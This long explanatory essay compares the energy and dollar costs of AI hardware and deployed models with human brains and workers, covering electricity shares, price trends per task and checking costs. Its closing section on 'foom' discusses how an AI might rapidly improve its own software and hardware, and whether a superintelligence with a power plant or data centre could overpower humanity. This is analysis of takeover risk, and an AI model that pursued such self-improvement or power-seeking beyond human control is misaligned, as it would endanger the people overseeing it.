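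Users can share the cost of training a model in a skill only if many of them need that skill. A firm that wants a model to learn its own procedures may have just a few hundred pages of examples and twenty employees who would use the model. The firm can start from a copy of a general model, which saves most of the training, but the model still has to learn the procedures from those few hundred pages. A new employee who spends a week learning the same procedures uses about 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, including during sleep.

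## Cost calculations: from joules to dollars

The 17 kilowatt-hours that a new employee uses in a week would cost about $1.40 at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates for electricity at American data centres. An employer spends far more than that on wages, and the owner of a computer spends far more on hardware than on electricity. The full cost of an operation has three parts:

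**cost per operation = hardware price ÷ operations over the hardware's life + joules per operation × price per joule + other running costs per operation**

Operations per joule, the measure at the centre of the dispute about the brain, directly affects only the second part. It indirectly affects some other running costs, such as the charge for cooling and housing the machine.

### One GPU over five years

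Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on a venture capital firm's website, gives purchase-order prices for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the generation before Rubin. A rack costs just under $5 million, or about $5.68 million installed and connected. Data Gravity spreads this cost over five years and allows $318,000 a year for housing the rack in a data centre.

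Each GPU draws up to 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Its share of the other processors, the network and the cooling brings the total to 2,120 watts. The electricity cost in the table is based on a constant draw of 2,120 watts, so it is somewhat too high, because an idle GPU draws less.

| Cost per GPU over five years | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, installed | $5.68 million ÷ 72 | 78,900 |
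| Electricity | 2.12 kW × 43,800 hours × $0.0834 | 7,700 |
| Data-centre charge | $318,000 × 5 ÷ 72 | 22,100 |
| Total | | 108,700 |

Electricity is 7% of the total. If the data-centre charge already includes electricity, the total is $101,000 and electricity's share is nearly 8%. If the hardware performed ten times as many operations per joule, the electricity would cost $770 and the total would fall by 6% or 7%. Electricity would cost as much as the hardware only if its price rose tenfold, to about 85 cents per kilowatt-hour.

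If the GPU works 80% of the time at its peak 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations a second, it performs 1.9 × 10^24 operations in five years, or about 1.7 × 10^19 per dollar. Real programs run well below peak speed, which raises the cost of each operation but hardly changes electricity's share of it.

The share of time a GPU is busy affects its cost per hour of use more than its energy efficiency does. Data Gravity calculates that an hour of use costs $2.88 if the GPU is busy 80% of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60% of the time. The $0.96 difference is about five times what the tenfold gain in operations per joule would save.

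### Energy's share at a large site

Electricity's share of the cost is almost the same in Epoch AI's model of a whole data centre. In the model, from *The finances of AI*, a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the building cost over the life of the equipment, with a charge for capital, brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of this total.

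The model assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. The site would then use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing $590 million, or 7% of the total.

Electricity's share of the total depends on how long the hardware lasts. If it lasts only three years, Epoch AI puts the total at about $13 billion a year, of which electricity is less than 5%. If it lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 billion a year and electricity's share rises to just over 8%.

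A more efficient machine also needs less cooling equipment and fewer electrical substations. Epoch AI's figures imply that buildings and power equipment make up about $14 billion of the $38 billion, or roughly $1.8 billion a year. If a developer did the same work with a tenth of the power, and this part of the site shrank in proportion, the developer would save about $1.6 billion a year. Together with the $0.5 billion saved on electricity, that is 25% of the total annual cost. This is an upper limit, because some building costs don't depend on power. At an existing site, the developer would save only on electricity, or about 6% of the total.

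### What a brain-sized agent would cost

Cannell's 2022 cost estimates in *Brain Efficiency* are for an agent that doesn't yet exist. They assume that researchers have worked out what is still unknown about the brain and can build a brain-sized network that learns as people do. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could then train 1,000 agents together in a month or less, for about $1 million. In one month, the agents would gain a combined 1,000 months (83 years) of experience. Each agent would draw about 1 kilowatt.

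In the discussion under the post, Cannell put power and cooling at $2,000 a year per agent, which works out to 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Epoch AI's price, with 14% added for cooling and other overheads, the bill would be about $830. He estimated that renting the hardware, including power, would cost $5,000 a year from the cheapest suppliers and $20,000 for the GPUs that businesses usually rent. At $20,000, he thought the agent would have little or no advantage over people in low-paid physical work, but might cost a tenth as much as a programmer or researcher.

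GPU rents have risen since then. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), citing the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that an H100 cost slightly less than $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table applies Cannell's assumption of one GPU per agent to current prices:

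| Hardware | Dollars per hour | Dollars per agent-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's range, 2022 | 0.57–2.28 | 5,000–20,000 |
| H100, market price in August 2026 | about 3.00 | 26,000 |
| H100, Nebius | 4.50 | 39,000 |
| GB300, owned by a very large buyer | 2.31 | 20,000 |
| GB300, rented | 5.00 | 44,000 |
| B300, Nebius | 9.50 | 83,000 |

The newer GPUs could each run more than one agent. At peak 4-bit speed, a GB300 performs enough operations for 15 agents at 10^15 operations a second each, so renting one would cost $2,900 per agent-year. At a tenth of its peak speed, the cost would be $29,000. Cannell's figure of $20,000 for business GPUs falls between these two, so better chips have not clearly made his agent cheaper to rent.

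All these prices assume that many agents share the same network. Cannell's brain-sized network takes up 125 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 450 GB300s. Someone who wanted a single agent would have to rent all of them, for about $20 million a year.

### The same calculation in 2015

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* made similar calculations with 2015 prices, and its results depend heavily on which of the brain's functions the hardware has to match. Matching the brain's arithmetic cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour, a wide range because AI Impacts allowed for 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. Matching its communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, including energy. Storing the brain's contents on disk cost at most 7 cents an hour.

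At the large buyer's price of $2.31 an hour, 16-bit operations on a GB300 now cost about 1/76 of the 2015 price. This lowers AI Impacts' range for arithmetic to between 3 cents and $9 billion an hour. At 10^15 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough, the cost would be 92 cents an hour, or about $8,100 a year.

This fall is slower than AI Impacts' figures suggested. The price of computation had been falling about tenfold every four years, and at that rate it would have dropped 560-fold by 2026. Counting 4-bit operations gives a drop of about 450-fold, but those operations are much less precise.

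AI Impacts expected the price of communication to fall at the same rate as the price of arithmetic. If communication also became 76 times cheaper, matching the brain's communication would still cost about $60 to $2,200 an hour. That is much more than the arithmetic would cost, except under the highest estimates of how many operations the brain performs.

### The bird and plane objection

Much of the 2022 discussion was about whether it matters how many joules an artificial mind uses. One commenter wrote that AI researchers don't aim to match the brain's energy efficiency, just as aeroplane builders didn't aim to match a bird's. Planes are faster than birds and carry heavier loads. The commenter also believed that energy was less than 10% of the cost of computing, and the 2026 figures support this.

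Another commenter argued that energy could matter in principle without much influencing which designs people choose, and compared it to cheese. An AI that needed a billion kilograms of cheese every second would be impractical, but nobody ranks AI designs by their cheese consumption, because real ones need hardly any.

Cannell replied that an AI using a billion times as much energy as a brain would probably be too expensive to train. The commenter agreed, but said that a factor of a thousand would not be a serious problem. Cannell accepted this too, and thought GPUs were only about a hundred times less efficient than the brain. Converting these factors into electricity bills shows why the two could agree:

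| Power relative to a 20-watt brain | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 watts | $15 |
| 100 | 2 kilowatts | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 20 kilowatts | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 kilowatts | $150,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 gigawatts | $15 billion |

Cannell put the limit for a commercially useful AI at a factor of about 10,000, because the AI has to compete with human workers. At that level, an AI working at human speed would use $150,000 of electricity a year, more than most people earn. At a factor of 100, the bill would be small compared with almost any full-time wage in a rich country.

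A mind that costs more to run can still be worth buying if it does better work. One commenter argued that an agent slightly below human level that cost $20,000 a year would change little, but that a few more years of research would produce one smarter than a smart person for the same price. The second agent would give more intelligence per dollar even without any improvement in operations per joule.

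The same reasoning applies to chips. In the GPU example, doubling the electricity use adds 7% to the total cost, or 27% if the data-centre charge doubles as well. Making the chip 50% faster by doubling its power use would therefore still lower the cost of each operation.

### Whether energy will become a larger share

Cannell agreed that energy was not holding back the first human-level systems, and said the main obstacle was knowledge. His claim was about what happens later, as chips approach their physical limits. He described a series of barriers, each leaving fewer kinds of computer able to improve. The first came when shrinking a transistor stopped reducing its power use in proportion, ending the rapid gains of processors that carry out instructions one at a time.

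Cannell expects energy to be the next limit on GPU improvement. After that, he thinks only hardware that keeps memory and calculation together could improve much further. Once that hardware reached its own limits, only reversible and quantum computers would be left. One critic replied that including this explanation in the post would have removed the objection.

Slower progress could raise energy's share, because owners would have less reason to replace their chips if new ones were hardly better. According to the formula, using the GB300 for ten years instead of five would halve its hardware cost per year and raise electricity's share from 7% to 11%, ignoring repairs.

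Lower profit margins on chips would have a similar effect. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, according to Epoch AI. Much of this difference arises because the comparison counts what Google pays its partners to manufacture chips it designed, while the GB300's price also includes Nvidia's margin. If servers at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site became 2.5 times cheaper, electricity would rise to about 11% of the total cost.

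Performance per dollar has also been rising faster than performance per joule. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a switch to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

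At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, an improvement of about 29% a year. If that trend and the fall in chip prices both continued, and all other non-electricity costs fell as fast as chip prices, electricity's share of total cost would rise from 7% to about 24% in ten years and to half in about 18. This supports Cannell's prediction that energy will matter more, but for a different reason, since this calculation assumes that chips keep improving. However, three years of price data are far too few to reliably support projections this long.

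### Rising prices in 2026

The market moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when even old GPUs became more expensive to rent, which reduced electricity's share of the price. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents had risen 160% since January for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the six-year-old A100 had risen too. Silicon Data's figures show a much smaller increase for the B200, from slightly under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

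Nvidia gave similar evidence in November. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch, and that all the computing capacity Nvidia had supplied to cloud companies was in use. Some companies renewing long contracts for older GPUs paid twice the original price.

Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for the text AI models produce is growing about tenfold a year at current prices, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better software makes up some of the difference by letting the same chips produce more text.

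Memory is one cause of the shortage. It made up 63% of AI chip component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, according to *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* in The New Indian Express. The price of one Nvidia workstation GPU rose from $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026.

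Cannell predicted something like this in 2022. If a rented GPU could do a programmer's work for a tenth of the wage, he said, companies would bid up rents until chip factories could raise their output. The price of hardware would then depend on what the work was worth, and the cost of energy would have little influence on it.

### When a site can't get more power

Energy can be cheap and still be scarce. A data centre may pay 8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it receives but be unable to get a larger connection at any price. For such a site, operations per joule determines how much work it can do:

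**operations per second = watts available × operations per joule**

Rental prices give an idea of what more power would be worth. According to SemiAnalysis, a GB300 costs a very large buyer $2.31 an hour to own, including electricity, and rents for $5.00. An owner who rented it out all the time would make $2.69 an hour while using 2.12 kilowatt-hours, or $1.27 per kilowatt-hour, which is 15 times the price of the electricity. An owner with GPUs waiting for a power connection would therefore pay a lot for more power, even though electricity is only a small part of the cost of owning them.

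At a site limited to 100 megawatts, a tenfold gain in operations per joule for the whole system would let the owner sell ten times as much work, even though the cost per operation might fall by only 6% to 25%. The owner would have to buy ten times as much computing capacity, which would cost ten times as much unless the new chips were cheaper per operation.

Improving the GPU alone would achieve much less. GPUs account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If they became ten times as efficient and everything else used the same power per operation, the site could do only about 1.6 times as much work. SemiAnalysis's figures for the GB300 imply that the GPU uses two-thirds of the power, in which case the site could do about 2.5 times as much. The gain would be somewhat larger in practice, because more efficient GPUs also need less cooling.

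Nvidia, which sells the chips, makes the strongest claims for the value of efficiency at such sites. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says that cooling and other losses can leave only about 60% of grid electricity for useful work. On another page, Nvidia estimates that a one-megawatt site can produce 180,000 tokens a second with GPUs from the H100's generation. It claims that Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, gives "up to 50x higher AI factory output" from the same power. But this figure seems to be a tenfold gain in speed for each user multiplied by an almost fivefold gain in total output, so it doesn't mean 50 times as many tokens.

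### How scarce power is

AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates this to about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Power also influences where companies build in the United States, and many choose states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles. In China, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes the pace of power construction as a key constraint on computing.

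Other evidence suggests that the shortage is less severe. Demand forecasts often rely on the queues of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that speculative and duplicate applications inflate these queues. It accepts that the pressure on the grid is real. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, according to Epoch AI, though data centres' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years.

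The rise in GPU purchase prices suggests that chips and memory are scarce in their own right, because companies would have little reason to pay more for new GPUs if they had warehouses full of ones they couldn't connect to power. High rents don't reveal whether chips or power are the main limit, since a shortage of either reduces the number of GPUs in use. Power limits some sites and countries more than others.

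Improvements in energy efficiency have already made it easier to supply electricity for the growth in computing power. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If operations per joule rise by 29% a year, the electrical power supply for new chips only has to about double each year, instead of also growing 2.5-fold.

Efficiency could matter much more if AI did a large share of the world's work. AI data centres had a capacity of 30 gigawatts in 2025, enough to run 30 million of Cannell's agents at 1 kilowatt each. *Brain Efficiency* suggests that the world could support billions of agents without dramatically increasing its total power production, but even one billion would need 1,000 gigawatts, over 30 times the 2025 capacity. If better software and brain-like hardware reduced each agent's power use to 10 watts, as Cannell expects eventually, 30 gigawatts could run 3 billion.

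Those agents would still need chips and memory. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models.

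## Deployed systems: energy and price per task, compared with people

AI systems already do some of the same work as people, so we can compare the energy and money each needs to finish a task without knowing how many operations a brain performs.

### Joules per word

Much paid work is explaining and summarising in words, so Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute. At 20 watts, a brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or about 6 joules per word. Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, so the range is 4 to 12 joules per word.

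Olin-Ammentorp takes the machines' energy use from the same measurements of 12 language models that show the effect of batching. An average word takes about two tokens, so a model uses less energy per word than the speaker if it uses less than 3 joules per token. As a group, the models used clearly less energy per word than people. The difference was easily statistically significant, but the test used an assumed spread of speaking speeds for people, not measurements of people at work.

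Speech is also a questionable proxy for thought, and Olin-Ammentorp accepts that the estimate can be challenged on this point. In the estimate's defence, people produce around ten bits a second in many activities, including solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games. But people talk much faster than they produce considered work. Someone who takes half an hour to write a 300-word answer uses 36,000 joules, or 120 per word, which is 20 times the figure for speech.

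Models also do work that doesn't appear in the answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and users often never see them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites estimates equivalent to 0.36 to 7.2 joules per output token, depending on the size of the model. The last row of this table assumes that a reasoning model writes 5,000 hidden tokens before giving a 300-word answer:

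| Case | Joules per word of the answer |
|---|---|
| Person speaking, brain only | 6 |
| Person speaking, whole body at 100 watts | 30 |
| Person writing 300 words in half an hour, brain only | 120 |
| Model with no hidden reasoning | 0.7–14 |
| Model with 5,000 hidden tokens | 7–134 |

Hidden reasoning can therefore remove the model's advantage over a person speaking, though not necessarily over someone writing. The energy estimates are from 2025, and newer chips may use less energy per token.

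Harder problems need far more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. At 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, GPT-5.2 would have used 0.5 to 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for 25 to 500 hours. The model used less energy than a mathematician's brain only if the mathematician would have needed longer than that to solve as many problems.

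The low figures for models also depend on batching. In the earlier example of a Rubin GPU running a network of 100 billion weights, generating text for only one user at a time would take about 10 joules per word, more than speech takes.

### Dollars per task

These differences in energy hardly affect what an employer pays. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, producing a million words at 6 joules each takes 14 cents' worth of electricity. A speaker paid $30 an hour would cost $2,500 for the same million words.

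A fair price comparison has to hold the quality of the work constant. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, proposes plotting each AI agent's and each person's score against the money spent, which shows how much it costs each of them to reach the same score. Suppose an AI scores 60% on a set of tasks for $1 per task but never gets above 70% at any price. A person scores 50% after $20 of work and 90% after $200. The AI is much cheaper if 60% is good enough, but only the person can reach 90%.

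The first AI system to reach a high score on a benchmark can be expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. At $30 an hour, the same money would pay a person to work on each puzzle for 100 hours.

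Once a model has reached a given score on a test, the price of matching it can fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. An expert paid $60 an hour who took half an hour per question would cost $30 per question, 100 times the price of the first model and 75,000 times that of the second.

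### Failed attempts and human checking

An exam question comes with a known answer, so marking it costs almost nothing. At work, somebody usually has to check the result, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If the checker catches every mistake and each new attempt has the same chance of success, then:

**cost per accepted task = (price per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success**

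Suppose a person who earns $60 an hour takes an hour to do a task. An AI attempts it for $2 and succeeds half the time. A colleague on the same pay takes ten minutes to check the result, which costs $10. The table shows what each improvement would be worth.

| Case | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| AI as described | $24.00 |
| Price per attempt falls tenfold | $20.40 |
| Success rate rises to 90% | $13.33 |
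| Checking becomes free | $4.00 |
| Person, with the same check and no failures | $70.00 |

A tenfold fall in the AI's price saves only 15%, because checking is most of the cost. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the same point about AI agents, whose work also involves retries, the software around the model and a person who approves the output. The reader therefore expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score.

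The table also understates the cost of using AI, because a model often fails the same task every time, and then a person has to do it. If the AI in the example can't do half of the tasks at all, each task costs $12 for the attempt and the check, plus an average of $35 for the person's work, or $47. If checking the AI's work took 40 minutes instead of ten, and checking a person's work took no longer than before, the total would rise to $77, which is more than it would cost without the AI.

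Published costs per task can leave out some of these expenses. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents to do professional work, averages the cost of runs that finished without a recorded execution error and drops any task with no such run. If ten runs cost $1 each and four crash, this method gives $1 per task, although the user has paid $10 for six results, or about $1.67 each, and some of those results may still be wrong.

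### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI measured the price per token of models that reach a given test score. Gundlach and colleagues, like Roodman and Bye, measured the price of getting the score itself. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) presents a price index covering models of all abilities, and Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks prices within each market tier.

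| Source | What is priced | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model that reaches a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7-fold |
| Du, economy models | A token from a model in that tier | 1.9-fold |
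| Du, mid-tier models | A token from a model in that tier | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because they multiply token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a test. If the price per token halves but a model writes ten times as many tokens, the answer costs five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues also started in April 2024, after a period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included almost ten times as many models per test.

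In the FrontierMath example, by contrast, GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini to reach the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is a rate of about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

How fast prices appear to fall depends as much on the level of performance as on the method. Epoch AI found that the token price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price of text from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 22-fold a year. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the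 lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

Prices also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a score falls by 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, but by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. One explanation they suggest is that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Studies of recently achieved scores will therefore show a faster fall than studies of older ones. The test's subject makes a smaller difference, with costs falling 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

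Zhu's estimate is so much lower mainly because the other studies track the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu estimates how price relates to capability across the whole market and how that relation shifts from month to month. The resulting measure, which economists call a hedonic index, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Even the cheapest models at each level of capability became cheaper more slowly in Zhu's data than in the earlier studies, which covered different periods and used different scores.

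All of this fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. An index that followed the list price of each existing model would have fallen only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of the total fall happened in two months of 2025, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu finds no reliable trend in the price per completed task. The central estimates are a rise of 36% a year from April 2025, a rise of 120% a year from September 2025, and a fall of 38% a year from March 2026, but all are compatible with no change. They use the number of tokens each model needed per task, which was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest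 prices, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the 13-fold annual fall.

### The dispute over running costs

The price of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, as those models became larger and generated more reasoning text. About half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per test, but the share was much smaller for software engineering and competition mathematics.

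The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these costs will be a lasting burden. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, he thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users share the cost of training, but longer outputs raise the cost of each use.

He also considers reinforcement learning a poor use of computation. In a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model, using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many percentage points. Matching the larger gain would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much computation.

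Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need longer outputs, but doubts that the high costs will last. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and notes that Ord's figures for the cost of longer tasks cover only models that were the best available at their release. If reproducing a complex piece of software cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

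Epoch AI is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. It comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study, a newer method gained more than twice as much from additional computation as an older one, though in much smaller experiments.

Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different buyers. Buyers who always want the best model may face rising bills, as Ord expects, but those who want a fixed job done can wait for the price to fall. Replacing a person in an existing job is closer to the second case, because the standard the AI has to meet stays roughly the same.

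An AI that first does a job at ten times a person's cost would match the person's cost after one year if prices fall tenfold annually, after about 17 months if they fall fivefold, and after four and a half years at the rate of Zhu's index. These times leave out the cost of checking the AI's work, which would stay the same.

Epoch AI adds that the trend it reports could slow. Models below some minimum size probably can't do complex work, however well they are trained using a larger model. Small models trained this way also seem less reliable than their test scores suggest.

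### Profit, subsidy and discounts

Prices are an imperfect measure of what it costs to run a model. If a company sells answers at twice their cost one year and half their cost the next, the price falls fourfold with no improvement in efficiency. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that AI companies are using investors' money to subsidise users, and that including these losses would make the measured fall in price much slower.

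Subsidy probably can't explain most of the fall. A 13-fold annual decline is 169-fold over two years. A company that went from charging double its costs to charging a tenth of them would lower its price only 20-fold, and could do so only once. Open-weight models provide better evidence because anyone can download and run them, so competition leaves little room for a markup. From the prices of these models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given score about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the figure for GPQA Diamond at 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and the contribution of cheaper hardware at about 1.3-fold. Together these lower the cost about fourfold a year, somewhat below the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' overall range.

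A low price may also not cover the cost of developing the model. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Developers have to recover this money from users or investors, even if each answer is cheap to produce.

List prices can also be higher than what customers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts and companies charge less for work that can wait or for text that a model has recently processed. Zhu had only list prices, so if discounts grew over the period, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index.

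### Tests and ordinary work

Nearly all of these trends come from tests with short, definite answers. The five tests that Roodman and Bye use cover mathematics, science and games. Their price data begin in 2023, and the figures for earlier years are extrapolations, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes.

Models can also do better on a well-known test than on similar work, because developers train for it or because its questions have leaked into the training data. Zhu checked nine of the tests that link older and newer models on the capability scale, and six showed patterns that such leaks could explain. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in prices to between 29% and 32% a year. Two price studies could therefore rank models the same way and still disagree widely about how much cheaper capability has become.

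Ordinary work also includes instructions that a client never wrote down and mistakes that are discovered months later. An employer who knows only an AI's price per test question would still have to measure how often the AI fails on the firm's own tasks and how long its work takes to check.

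## Software progress and the argument about sudden improvement

Better algorithms have been cutting the cost of reaching a given test score about threefold a year, much faster than cheaper hardware has. One of Cannell's main reasons for studying the brain was to find out whether an AI as capable as a person could make itself vastly more capable within days or weeks, an event known as a hard takeoff, or "foom".

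In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the closer the brain is to practical limits, the less room chips have to improve after matching it, and the less likely a sudden leap becomes.

### The argument step by step

By April 2023, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, Cannell had widened the argument to include software and the number of chips an AI can get. He treats intelligence as limited by energy or by money, whichever runs out first:

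**intelligence = the smaller of (intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules) and (intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars)**

A thousandfold gain could therefore come from software that is ten times better, chips that are ten times as efficient and a budget ten times as large. To rule out a sudden leap, Cannell needs four premises:

- Hardware that matches the brain can improve little further.
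- An AI can't quickly get far more hardware of the existing kind.
- Software has no room for a sudden large gain.
- Becoming vastly more capable takes many orders of magnitude of improvement in all these factors combined.

### Better chips come too slowly to matter

Steven Byrnes, who later disputed Cannell's physics of wires, questioned the link between human-level AI and brain-level hardware in 2022. He expected the first human-level AI to run on hardware far less efficient than the brain, because developers are happy to use banks of GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts. The hardware would then still have room to improve, even if the brain were perfect:

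**remaining gain = (brain's efficiency ÷ AI hardware's efficiency) × (physical limit ÷ brain's efficiency)**

Cannell's own figures leave room for a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency after AI reaches human level. He expects early agents to use about 1 kilowatt each, 100 times his figure for the brain, and he estimates that the brain is about a factor of ten from the practical limit.

However, none of this gain would come quickly. If the energy efficiency of GPUs keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 1,000-fold gain will take 27 years and a millionfold gain will take 54. Cannell's estimate of about two decades for a millionfold gain assumes a doubling every year. An AI might design chips much faster than people, but factories would still have to make them, and Cannell puts the lead time for new GPUs at months or years.

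Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. It predicts that AI will take over the software work first and chip production last, with delays shortest for software and longest for chip production.

Byrnes similarly listed three routes faster than new chip designs: better code, more or better training, and more of the existing chips. He left out better chips because a "hard takeoff" usually means one that lasts months at most. Cannell replied that his model also treats knowledge of algorithms as the main limit on building human-level AI.

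A sudden takeoff therefore wouldn't require large headroom in hardware. Nor would large headroom be enough to cause one, unless there were a way to make new computers without ordinary chip factories. Yudkowsky has long expected a superintelligent AI to develop nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule.

The brain's efficiency is more relevant here. Cannell argues that living cells are already practical nanomachines working near the thermodynamic limits. He says a computer built with similar technology would resemble a million brains in vats and take years or decades to train. One critic replied that in Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology arrives only after better algorithms have made the AI superintelligent.

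### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this debate took place, objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. People use very little of the energy they produce to run their brains, so an AI with access to a power plant would have plenty of energy to spare. Habryka didn't see why energy per operation mattered, even if Cannell was right about it.

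Cannell replied, using 2023 figures, that a one-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs, but that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year and the data centre would probably cost over $100 billion. He doubted that the resulting AI could overpower humanity.

Cost and supply have since become smaller obstacles. AI data centres totalled 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and each gigawatt costs about $38 billion. An AI still couldn't build such a site in weeks, but it might not need to if its developers had already built one.

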